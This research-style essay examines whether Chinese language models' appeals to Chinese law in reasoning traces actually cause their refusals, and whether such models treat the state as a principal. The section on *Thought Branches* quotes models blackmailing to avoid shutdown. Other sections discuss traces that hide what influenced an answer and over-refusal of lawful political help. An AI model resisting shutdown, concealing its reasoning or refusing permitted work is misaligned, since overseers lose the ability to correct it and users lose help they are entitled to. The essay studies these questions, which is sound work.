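The closest known match to deliberative alignment with Chinese law is DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 modified by Zhejiang University and Huawei. Their documentation, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, describes a Chinese and English training set that is based on domestic and foreign laws, regulations and "core values" and includes safety reasoning. The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring* reported that Huawei called the model "nearly 100 percent successful" in preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics, and that DeepSeek had no apparent part in the project. DeepSeek-R1-Safe shows that a developer can train a model this way, but not that DeepSeek did so with R1 or Alibaba with Qwen3.5-9B.

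The kind of training example may also determine whether a model writes out any reasoning before it refuses. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compares versions of one model, Deepthought-8B, on the same harmful request. The version trained on bare refusals refused without reasoning, while the version trained to reason over safety codes wrote out a chain of reasoning first. This is one printed example, but the contrast resembles the one between R1's empty traces and Qwen3.5-9B's legal routine.

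If the system prompt is blank, the cited rule did not come from the operator's instructions. It is harder to tell whether the model was trained to recite the rule or is drawing on general knowledge. A model that has learned a written policy should repeat the policy's categories and wording across unrelated questions, and the best evidence would be details that no public document contains. Qwen3.5-9B's routine is regular enough to suggest that the model learned it from training examples, but it has little legal content. If Alibaba had trained the model to reason over the Interim Measures, more traces would probably mention what Article 4 forbids.

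Researchers could test where the citations come from by fine-tuning an uncensored base model on refusals to answer questions about Chinese politics, with traces that never mention the law. If the model began to cite the law, the citations would have to come from its earlier training. Researchers could also tell an American model in its system prompt that it is a Chinese company's assistant. If its traces then read like Qwen3.5-9B's, the wording of Qwen's traces would be weak evidence about how Alibaba trained it.

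### Three causal arrangements

Suppose a model reads a question about Tiananmen, writes that Chinese law forbids an answer, and refuses. The legal sentence and the refusal could be connected in three ways:

- **The appeal to law produces the refusal.** The model could still have answered when it finished reading the question, and the legal sentence tipped it into refusing. Without the sentence, it would answer.
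- **An earlier verdict produces both.** The network's activations already favour refusal before the trace begins, and they lead to the legal sentence as well as the refusal. Without the sentence, the model would still refuse.
- **The verdict works partly through the trace.** It makes a refusal likely from the start, and also makes the legal sentence likely, which raises the chance of refusal further.

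The signals s314 found in Qwen3.5-9B before the trace began make the pure form of the first arrangement unlikely, but they are consistent with the other two.

A trace can also mislead readers in two ways. It may omit a rule that affects the answer, as would be true of R1's empty traces if a rule is behind them, or it may mention a rule that has no effect on the answer. In one example in *RealSafe-R1*, the user wants to hold a large event without alerting law enforcement. R1's trace mentions that this may be illegal and that the user may be avoiding political repression, but R1 still helps by recommending encrypted messaging apps. When a model cites a rule and then refuses, it is much harder to tell if the rule had no effect, because the answer is what the rule would require.

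A sentence citing a rule could also have no effect on a model's answer and still correctly name a rule that does affect it. Similarly, a diabetic who turns down cake and says "too much sugar" has probably decided before speaking, but the explanation is still true.

### Measuring mention and effect

The two failures need separate measures:

naming rate = rule-driven refusals whose trace names the rule ÷ all rule-driven refusals

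sentence effect = refusal rate with the legal sentence − refusal rate with that sentence replaced and the rest of the trace kept

To calculate the naming rate, researchers have to know which refusals the rule caused. This is easiest when the rule is in the system prompt, because they can remove it. In a hypothetical example, a researcher makes up a regulation that bans discussion of dams. Without the regulation, the model reliably answers each of 200 questions about dams. With it, the model refuses 120 of them, so the regulation caused those 120 refusals. If 90 of their traces name the regulation and 30 don't, the naming rate is 90 ÷ 120, or 75 percent.

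The researcher then takes the 90 traces that name the regulation and replaces the sentence naming it with a neutral remark about dams. The model writes many answers to each version. If it refuses 95 percent of the time with the original sentence and 89 percent with the neutral one, the sentence effect is 6 percentage points. The regulation clearly affects refusals, since the model answered every question without it, but the sentence about it has little effect. If the refusal rate instead dropped to 30 percent, the effect would be 65 points, and the refusals would depend heavily on the sentence.

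A small effect may understate the legal sentence's influence, because the rest of the trace may include a line such as "so I should decline". The model may have written that line because of the legal sentence, and the line could be enough to produce a refusal even after the legal sentence is replaced. The researcher could instead cut the trace after the replaced sentence and let the model write the rest, but the model may then bring up the regulation again. It would be best to report both versions.

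For Chinese law, the naming rate is harder to measure because nobody can remove a rule that the model learned in training. The closest substitute for removing it is probably to tell the model, truthfully, that it is running on a private server in Toronto and serves nobody in mainland China. If it refused just as often, the law's actual scope would not be affecting its answers, though a cruder learned rule, such as "Chinese law forbids this topic", still might be.

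Nobody appears to have published the sentence effect for appeals to Chinese law. In related work on a small distilled R1, Yang and colleagues noticed that traces ending in refusal emphasized ethical reasons, and that these reasons disappeared when they steered the model away from refusing. But they did not test whether removing the ethical reasoning would make the model comply more often, and they write that they have not established whether it caused the refusals.

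### Hints in multiple-choice tests

Most of the controlled evidence on faithfulness comes from experiments with hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. The share of these traces that mention the hint is a kind of naming rate, with the hint in place of the rule.

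In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint influenced the models, Claude acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young repeated the experiment with twelve open-weight models, 498 questions and more explicit hints. R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of the hints that influenced it, compared with 39 percent in the earlier experiment. Young attributes the difference to the more explicit wording, possible updates to the hosted version of R1, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second way of classifying the same traces put R1's rate at 94.8 percent. R1's measured faithfulness rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers word the hint and who judges the trace.

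The rates did not differ consistently between Chinese and American models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate, 89.9 percent, and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest, 39.7 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was at 84.9 percent. The rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4 percent of influential hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5 percent of those that cited an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

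Young also compared traces with final answers, using a rougher keyword search. On average, about 87.5 percent of traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 percent of answers did. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, though an answer to an exam question doesn't usually need to explain how the model reached it. If political questions showed the same gap, audits that grade only the final answer would miss most mentions of a rule.

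These tests probably count some coincidences as influence. Young ran each question once without a hint, and a model that was nearly evenly split between two options might have switched to the hinted one by chance. Its trace would then correctly leave out the hint and still count as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more broadly that a trace can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because a network's computation may not translate neatly into a series of steps. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), by contrast, warns against treating traces as explanations. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret models.

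### When the model needs its reasoning

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, replied to the hint studies in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR's main argument is that the hints were too easy. A model can take in "the answer is A" while reading the prompt, so it doesn't need to write about it. If a hint takes several steps to work out, the model needs to write out those steps in its trace, where they should be visible.

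METR tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B with maths problems that the models could not solve unaided. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer directly, and others hid it in puzzles or code. To see which clues required reasoning, the researchers measured how well each model could solve them without a chain of thought.

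Among 21,272 responses where the model needed its trace to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's test is more lenient than the standard in the hint studies. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace that works out 23 but attributes the numbers to a dream would pass because the calculation is visible. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of admitting to using a clue, even when the clue was hard.

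A trace about Chinese law could show every step towards a refusal but give the wrong source for the rule. It would still count as faithful under METR's lenient standard.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read traces, without seeing the clues, and judge whether a model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3 percent of the cases where a model had used a clue and 96.2 percent of the cases where a model hadn't. The detection rate was about 99 percent even for clues so easy that the models didn't need a trace to use them. So a trace can show that something unusual influenced an answer even when it doesn't state what that was.

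### Changing the reasoning itself

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested stated reasons more directly. They gave four models, including R1-0528, a scenario in which an AI agent can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. In some traces, the model gave self-preservation as a reason, with lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". For each sentence in a trace, the researchers had the model write a replacement and continue from there 100 times. If the same idea reappeared later, they intervened again until it stopped reappearing.

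Removing the self-preservation sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. Self-preservation sounded like the obvious motive, but the decision hardly depended on the models writing it down. Similarly, a refusal might not depend on the model writing that it has a duty to obey Chinese law.

*Thought Branches* also found that handwritten insertions meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point sometimes eliminated it. Researchers who replace a sentence that cites a rule with a handwritten one may therefore conclude too quickly that the original has no effect, so it is better to let the model generate the replacement.

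An influence can also affect a model's answer without being named in the trace. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled R1 model questions with a hint from a professor and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint and gave the model the same questions with increasingly long portions of those traces. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the portions grew, and the increase was usually gradual. A political verdict might form in the same way, through a series of small choices about which facts to recall and whose view to give first, without any mention of a rule.

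In 2026, researchers used similar interventions on more models and tasks. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted hints into the traces of R1 and two Qwen3 models and compared 30,000 of the resulting answers with 15,000 ordinary ones. They found that the traces influenced the outputs.

How much models rely on their written reasoning seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct reasoning traces, introduced an error into one step, cut the trace there and had the model continue. Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT followed an altered number to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school-level maths problems and in 64.5 percent on harder arithmetic. The pattern also held for Llama but was weaker in a distilled version of R1, which was generally less affected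 by errors.

On easy tasks, a model can ignore an error in its trace because it already knows the answer, while the trace still reflects the information it used. METR's detector worked well on easy clues, so Jia and Mu go too far in concluding that a trace is uninformative on easy tasks because the model ignores it.

A model that recites safety rules may not follow them, either. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on the safety reasoning of seven larger ones. The small models learned to reason in the same style but still gave unsafe answers, often after a trace that contained safety reasoning. Many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one in more than half of eight sampled responses. The unsafe responses were closer to the original model's internal activity, which suggests that the old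 behaviour persisted despite the new way of reasoning.

### Detecting false political answers from the inside

In work published in October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for falsehoods using a model's activations rather than its chain of thought. They trained probes, small classifiers that read those activations, to recognize when a model states something it has reason to regard as false. Most of the 163,016 training conversations contained statements that could be checked against something earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the conversation alone.

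One test used the 90 questions about China from Casademunt and colleagues. Six models answered each question repeatedly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to contain a falsehood. The researchers kept only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. They typically followed each answer with a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's readings for "Yes" and "No".

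All four types of probe achieved an AUC of at least 98 percent on every model except the smallest. This means that a probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one at least 98 percent of the time. These models' activations evidently differ between false and truthful answers, even when the false answer reads as a sincere statement of fact.

Dropping the unclear answers made the task easier. Subject matter may also have helped, because the test pooled answers to different questions, some of which probably drew far more falsehoods than others. The researchers also ran a test on exam questions that compared honest and false answers to the same question, and the larger models still did very well. Subject matter is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

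The political test concerns false statements, though, not refusals. It supports the idea that a model can represent something about its answer without writing it down, but it doesn't show that the model represents a rule. Researchers would need to train a probe for rules on different data, comparing refusals that follow a rule in the system prompt with refusals of the same requests for other reasons. If the probe also worked for invented rules, they could try it on Qwen3.5-9B's refusals about Tiananmen.

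### What carries over to political refusals

Recognizing Tiananmen Square as a forbidden topic takes very little reasoning, and R1 usually did it with an empty trace. Political refusals are therefore like METR's easy clues and Jia and Mu's easy maths problems, where a model can reach its answer without the trace. METR's most reassuring result, three failures in 21,272, comes from cases where the model could not.

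Some political requests require more reasoning. When CrowdStrike asked R1 for software for Falun Gong, the model often planned the program before refusing. Researchers could make a question about Tiananmen harder to recognize by putting it in a cipher, as in OpenAI's example, or by identifying the event only through a series of clues. The model would then have to work out the subject in its trace before objecting, and a rule cited after that point would be more likely to affect whether it refuses. A cited rule would also be more likely to have an effect if the model actually checked who was providing the service and where.

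Hint studies also measure how often a model fails to mention something that influenced its answer, while the main worry about rule-citing traces is that they might cite a rule that had no effect on the refusal. Even if R1 mentions three-quarters of the hints that influence it, we can't infer from that how many of the influences it mentions are real.

Another difference is that a hint is in the prompt, where the model can refer to it directly, while a trained habit has no corresponding text there. A model that refuses because of thousands of training examples may have no access to that fact and may instead give the most plausible reason available, which for a Chinese chatbot would be Chinese law.

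### How far to trust the citation

The best argument for trusting these traces is that they reveal something their developers would presumably rather not advertise. A model could instead give a polite excuse, such as that the topic is complicated or that it lacks information. Hint studies give this argument some support, since models were most likely to acknowledge the hints that involved breaking rules. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

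The citations also fit what is known about the law. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-9B to refuse because of its legal duties as a provider, the law is a cause of the refusal through the company's training decisions. A trace that mentions Chinese law would then be accurate about the origin of the behaviour, even if the sentence itself has no effect on the refusal.

But an admission is good evidence only if there was some reason not to make it. Nothing suggests that training penalized these models for mentioning compliance, and the training examples for R1-Safe and *RealSafe-R1* encouraged it by pairing refusals with reasoning about rules. The blackmail traces in *Thought Branches* are far more embarrassing than a remark about Chinese law, yet the motive stated in them had almost no effect on what the models did.

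The refusals also match the law only loosely, because Qwen3.5-9B avoids the topic of Catalonia too. Citations drawn from general knowledge about Chinese chatbots would fit about equally well.

The legal sentence probably does not start the refusal in Qwen3.5-9B, but it may help sustain it, as the trace seemed to do in the distilled R1 that Yang and colleagues studied. They studied a different model, and the refusals were not about Chinese law, so it is only a best guess that the verdict works partly through the trace in Qwen3.5-9B. Replacing the legal sentence in its traces would be an easy way to test this.

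## Whether the model treats the state as a separate principal

Even if the sentence about Chinese law in Qwen3.5-9B's traces helps to produce a refusal, it doesn't settle whom the model is acting for. The model might be following Alibaba, repeating a habit or serving the Chinese state, and on a question about Tiananmen Square all of these would look the same. The case for the state as a principal separate from the company rests on three premises:

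1. The trace gives the state's rules as reasons for how to answer.
2. Giving a party's rules as reasons means treating that party as an authority.
3. An authority distinct from the developer is a separate principal.

### Testing the premises

Only some traces give the state's rules as reasons. Qwen3.5-9B's routine mentions a duty to comply with Chinese law, but R1's "guidelines" aren't attributed to anyone, and the original R1 usually wrote nothing before a censored answer. Even when a trace cites a rule, the rule is a real reason for the answer only if it influences the answer.

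The step from treating rules as reasons to treating the state as an authority is weaker. Treating a party as an authority means doing what it requires because it requires it. A smuggler who plans a route around customs posts takes customs law seriously, but only as an obstacle. Qwen3.5-9B's routine goes on to mention a "compliance risk", which sounds more like the smuggler's concern. Models also cite rules whose makers have no special standing with them. GPT-OSS-20B refused to write out song lyrics "according to policy", but that is no reason to think it treats the music industry as a principal.

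Even a real authority is not necessarily a principal, since a town inspector can halt a contractor's work without becoming the client. The Chinese state would be more than an inspector if the model gave weight to its wishes where no rule applied. It is also hard to show that the state is distinct from the developer, because the two agree on the subject of nearly every example so far.

The argument is therefore not a proof. A model could cite Chinese law under several arrangements, and telling them apart requires looking at cases where they would lead to different behaviour.

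### Four readings of the same citation

The simplest reading is that the model has learned a list of subjects to avoid and a stock reply that includes the legal phrase. This would not require the network to represent who made the rule or why.

A model might instead treat law as a limit on everyone's conduct, just as drivers of every nationality stop at a red light in Shanghai. Its decisions would then depend on what the law requires and where it applies, but not on whether they would please the government.

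A model that cites a government rule in its chain of thought could also be following a developer's instruction that gives the rule as its reason. Similarly, a shop assistant who says "we can't sell that because of the licensing rules" is following the shop's policy, and would follow a new policy if the shop changed it.

Finally, the model could treat the state as a principal whose interests matter beyond the written rules. It would then defend the government's position even on matters that no regulation mentions, as a diplomat would.

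| Situation | Learned list | Limit on anyone's conduct | Developer's instruction | State as principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic that no rule covers | Answers, unless it resembles a listed topic | Answers | Avoids it if it could cause the developer trouble | Answers in a way that suits the state |
| User abroad, outside the law's reach | Refuses as usual | Answers | Refuses only if the developer wants that abroad too | Still favours the state |
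| Repealed rule | Refuses until retrained | Answers | Answers once the developer drops the instruction | Refuses if the state still seems to want it |
| User who claims to be a Chinese official | No change | Checks what the law allows | Treats the person as a user | Changes its answer, if it believes the claim |
| Conflict between state and developer | The topic decides | Follows the law where it applies | Follows the developer | Gives the state's wishes some weight of their own |

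Some of these predictions depend on what the model takes to be true. A model that doesn't know where it is running may assume it is in China, so a refusal on the Toronto server reveals little unless someone has told the model it is there. When a user who claims to be an official asks for a frank briefing on 1989, a model that served the state might give one, while another might become more guarded. The test is therefore whether the claim changes the response in either direction.

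A principal can also rank below another. Someone with two bosses can side with the senior one in every dispute and still do favours for the other. If a model followed its developer whenever the developer and the state disagreed, it could still treat the state as a lower-ranking principal.

### Help with lawful politics

Liu and colleagues' September 2026 factorial study has the most relevant behavioural evidence, although they turned reasoning off and so collected no traces. They tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese models (ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), and two small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B).

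In 216 requests, an ordinary citizen wanted help with peaceful political activity. Half were for help organizing other people for a protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting. The rest were for research or writing that the citizen would do alone, such as an opinion piece. The citizen either supported or opposed one of 18 government policies, from the minimum wage to voter ID, and the setting was China, a foreign democracy or a pair of invented towns. The requests covered every combination of activity type, position, policy and setting. Another 12 requests were for help with apolitical activities, such as organizing a book drive for a library.

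The table gives the share of political requests in English that each group of models refused. The last two columns pool all three settings.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented towns | Organizing others | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

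Kimi, for example, offered a practical framework for a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it pointed the user to official channels and said that citizens may express opinions "in accordance with the law". In that answer, the law limits what the user may do. This fits the idea of law as a limit on anyone's conduct better than the idea of law as a duty the model owes.

The Chinese models often refused to help people organize, even in support of the government. They turned down 53.7 percent of those requests, compared with 23.6 percent when the supporter was acting alone. For opponents of the government, the figures were 65.7 and 41.7 percent. The refusals to help supporters organize fit the Chinese censors' concern with collective action, since a government can be nervous about any crowd it did not call.

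The benefit to the state is less obvious when a model refuses to help a lone supporter. The four Chinese models refused 248 of their 288 requests about China. Of the 288, 72 came from a citizen acting alone in support of the government's policy. Even if all 40 requests that the models did not refuse were among those 72, the models refused the other 32, or 44 percent. Some of these refusals may have been corrections, since the policies included redistricting and campaign finance, which have no close equivalent in China. But many of the other policies, such as those on pensions and housing prices, concern ordinary subjects there.

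Liu and colleagues emphasize the opponents acting alone more, whose requests the Chinese models refused about 42 percent of the time across the three settings. They argue that authoritarian governments have reason to tolerate some criticism, because it alerts them to corruption and discontent. When a model blocks a complaint about pensions, the state loses that information. But the developer risks penalties if it allows too much, and loses little by blocking too much. By this argument, the excess refusals protect the company more than the state, so a learned list or a cautious developer's instruction is the more likely explanation.

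A classification check showed that most of the Chinese models could have refused more selectively. Liu and colleagues gave all four models the same requests in Chinese, in two wordings, and asked them to label the requests instead of helping. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi never refused to label the requests. They labelled 95.2 percent of the solitary political tasks as not mobilizing anyone and 99.8 percent of the organizing tasks as mobilizing. Yet they had refused to help with 20.6 percent of the requests they labelled as not mobilizing. The rate was 35.1 percent for DeepSeek and 7.9 percent for Kimi. These figures are provisional because they combine labels in Chinese with refusals in English.

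Doubao, by contrast, refused even to label 61 of the 72 items about organizing in China, counting both wordings, but only one item anywhere else. It labelled apolitical organizing in China without objection. The topic of political organizing in China seems to trigger a refusal whatever the user wants done with the text. That looks more like a list of banned topics than a judgement about whom an answer would harm.

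The four models' refusals to help also followed different patterns. Organizing made almost no difference to DeepSeek's refusal rate (−2 percentage points), but the setting made a large one. DeepSeek refused 90.3 percent of requests about China and 11.1 percent of those about foreign democracies. For Doubao, organizing raised refusals by 49 points on average. Hardly any of that increase can have come from China, where Doubao refused 71 of 72 requests, so the increase in the foreign and invented settings must have averaged more than 70 points. Doubao thus often refused to help organize lawful action in foreign cities such as Lyon and in invented towns, even though these requests had little bearing on Chinese law or the Chinese state.

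The American results are another reason not to treat refusals as evidence of loyalty. The study's regression implies that the American models refused about two-thirds of requests to organize opposition to the Chinese government, but almost never refused such requests in other settings. These models presumably don't serve Beijing, and more likely refused because organizing a protest in China is dangerous for the person asking. The same concern could explain some of the Chinese models' refusals, but not why they refused so many people acting alone.

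Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a provider's content review as refusals, so some of the Chinese figures may reflect service filters instead of the models. Refusals rose 19 percentage points more for organizing political activity than for organizing activities such as book drives, but this difference is based on only four models and is not statistically significant in a test that accounts for the small number (*p* = 0.26).

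Another set of prompts asked for help with authoritarian government, such as rigging elections, censoring the press and suppressing opposition. In a sample of 58 of these prompts, the Chinese models refused 88.8 percent and the American models 64.7 percent, so the Chinese models showed no general willingness to assist authoritarian rule. A more direct test of how the models treat claimed officials would have a user claim to work for a Chinese ministry and ask for the same help.

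### Chinese positions in answers about other countries

If a model served the state's interests beyond the written rules, one might expect it to promote Beijing's views in conversations about other countries. In *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, reported that two of the four Chinese models it tested often did. CEIAS asked DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics ranging from food to human rights. Claude scored each answer from 0, for no gratuitous mention of China, to 3, for an answer that barely addressed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

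DeepSeek V3.2 switched to official Chinese messaging in about a quarter of its answers on sensitive topics, and Kimi did so in about a third. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi produced a sentence about Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The models answered questions about food, geography and most economic subjects normally unless the questions concerned Taiwan. Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwanese cuisine began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

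The models' answers about Taiwan look like service to the state, but they could also come from a learned list of subjects. All four models often gave Beijing's position when asked about another country's policy on Taiwan. DeepSeek did so 81 percent of the time, Qwen 86 percent, Kimi 75 percent and GLM 42 percent. China cares a great deal about how other governments treat Taiwan, and a Chinese diplomat asked about Kenya's policy might well respond with China's. But Taiwan must also be among the most likely subjects on any learned list.

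The answers on human rights are easier to explain as training that spread too widely. The models seem to have learned official formulas for questions about human rights in China and then repeated them for other countries, much as Qwen3.5-9B's restrictions extended to questions about Kosovo. A diplomat asked about human rights in Estonia would gain little by changing the subject to human rights in China. CEIAS also found that the topic triggered these answers whether the country was China's partner or rival, whereas a shrewd advocate would treat Pakistan and the United States differently.

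However, the scores measured only the insertion of China or its official framing, so a harsh attack on the United States that contained neither would score 0. A model that served Beijing by criticizing its rivals could have gone unnoticed, which makes the lack of a difference between friends and rivals weaker evidence against loyalty.

The regulatory tests suggest how such a spread could happen without any loyalty. As CEIAS describes them, a model may wrongly refuse at most 5 percent of the harmless questions in its test set, but the companies probably write those questions themselves. A model that avoids many harmless questions close to the sensitive ones could therefore pass, as long as the test set doesn't include them.

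On the ten most sensitive topics, the share of answers with a score of 2 or 3 rose from 35 percent in English to 75 percent in Mandarin for DeepSeek, from 41 to 83 percent for Kimi and from 8 to 62 percent for GLM. Qwen stayed at about 14 percent. The Chinese government presumably cares most about readers of Chinese, so a model that served it might behave this way. But Mandarin text about human rights is more likely than English text to come from official sources, and a model that imitates its training text would show the same increase.

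Liu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The Chinese models they tested refused requests about China more often than requests about foreign democracies, but the gap shrank from 62 percentage points in English to 18 in Chinese. When they also counted partial, heavily qualified help as a failure, the gap in Chinese was still only 32 points. The models may have refused less about China or more about foreign democracies, but a special concern for the state's home audience should have widened the gap.

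CEIAS ran each question once per language through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies. Those companies may add their own system prompts or host modified versions of the models. The results therefore show what OpenRouter's users might see. Learning whether the models themselves produce these answers would require repeating the test on downloaded weights.

### Governments in published specifications

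American developers have published documents on whom their models should obey, in which a law can bind a model without the state being a principal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. None of them belongs to a government. The law applies through the root rules, which only OpenAI can write and which mostly prohibit things, such as contributing to illegal acts.

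OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, although the description of the root level now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws". Because of the word "applicable", a model that followed this description would have to check whether a law covers the case, the step that Qwen3.5-9B's routine leaves out.

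Governments can still influence an OpenAI model through the company. In the 2025 text, OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes to a model's behaviour because of local laws, and it exempts legal compliance from its limits on local versions. Under this policy, the instruction comes from the developer, which gives the state as its reason.

OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own. Similarly, satisfying the regulator could be Alibaba's goal without being Qwen's.

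Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names Anthropic, operators (businesses that build on the model) and users as Claude's principals, but not governments. It does refer to the law, justifying Anthropic's final say on safety partly on the grounds that current laws and norms make the company responsible for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action, but neither company's document ranks a state alongside the developer.

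Both documents describe what the companies intend, and a trained model may behave differently. They are useful here mainly because readers can compare a trace with them. If Alibaba published such a ranking for Qwen, it would be much easier to tell whether a line about Chinese law reflected company policy.

### Setting a state against a developer

Neither Liu and colleagues nor CEIAS tested what a model does when a state's rule conflicts with an instruction from the developer or the user. That would be the most direct test of whether the model treats the state as a separate principal, and researchers could run it on a downloaded copy of Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning turned on.

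The first round should use a subject that nobody has trained the model to avoid, such as lighthouses. One text tells the model to leave out the year in which a lighthouse was built, and another, from Alibaba, tells it to include the year. Anyone can then see which instruction the answer followed. The researchers attribute the ban to China's internet regulator in some conversations, to Norway's regulator in others, and to a club of lighthouse enthusiasts in the rest, without changing the wording. The club shows how often the model obeys a ban from a source with no authority. The main measure is:

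special weight of the Chinese state = share of answers that obey the Chinese regulator − share that obey the Norwegian regulator

If the model obeyed both regulators 60 percent of the time and the club 15 percent, the special weight would be zero, and the model would seem to respect regulators in general. If it obeyed the Chinese regulator 60 percent of the time and the other two 15 percent, the special weight would be 45 percentage points.

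The model might still give the Chinese regulator special weight because it believes that Chinese law applies and Norwegian law doesn't. So the researchers would also vary the legal position and state it clearly in the prompt. The ban might be in force where the model is running, in force only in mainland China while the model runs in Toronto, or repealed. In another version, there would never have been a ban, only an official's remark that the government would prefer answers without dates. A model that treats law as a limit on conduct should ignore the Chinese regulator in every version except the first. If the government's preference alone changed the answers in Toronto, against Alibaba's express instruction, the state would look much more like a principal.

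Alibaba's text should say that the company knows about the ban and accepts the consequences. Otherwise, a model that simply follows its developer might obey the regulator because it assumes that Alibaba would want it to. Repeating the experiment with the user in Alibaba's place would show whether the state outranks users. A user who claims to be an official could supply the state's preference.

The second round would replace lighthouses with Tiananmen Square or Taiwan. If the model refused at the same rate regardless of the texts' content or source, the best explanation would be a learned list of topics. The first round couldn't reveal such a list, because lighthouses wouldn't be on it.

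A rule in the system prompt seems to have the operator's backing, so the two texts should appear together, in varying order, where neither has an advantage. The model may also doubt that a message comes from Alibaba or a regulator. Running the same conversations on an American model would help, because if it deferred to the Chinese regulator as much as Qwen did, Qwen's deference would not be evidence of a special relationship.

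The researchers should first check that the test can detect when a model treats the state as a separate principal. They could train one copy of a model to avoid a list of subjects, another to obey the law where it applies, a third to follow its developer, and a fourth to promote the interests of an invented country. If the test can't tell these copies apart, a result of zero would be very little evidence that Qwen doesn't treat the state as a separate principal.

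Researchers would then know which texts had changed the answers, so they could use the traces in a way they can't now. If Qwen3.5-9B cited Chinese law equally often whether the prompt said the law was in force or repealed, the citation would be a stock phrase. Citations that appeared mainly where the Chinese regulator's text had changed the answer would be much better evidence of what the model was responding to.
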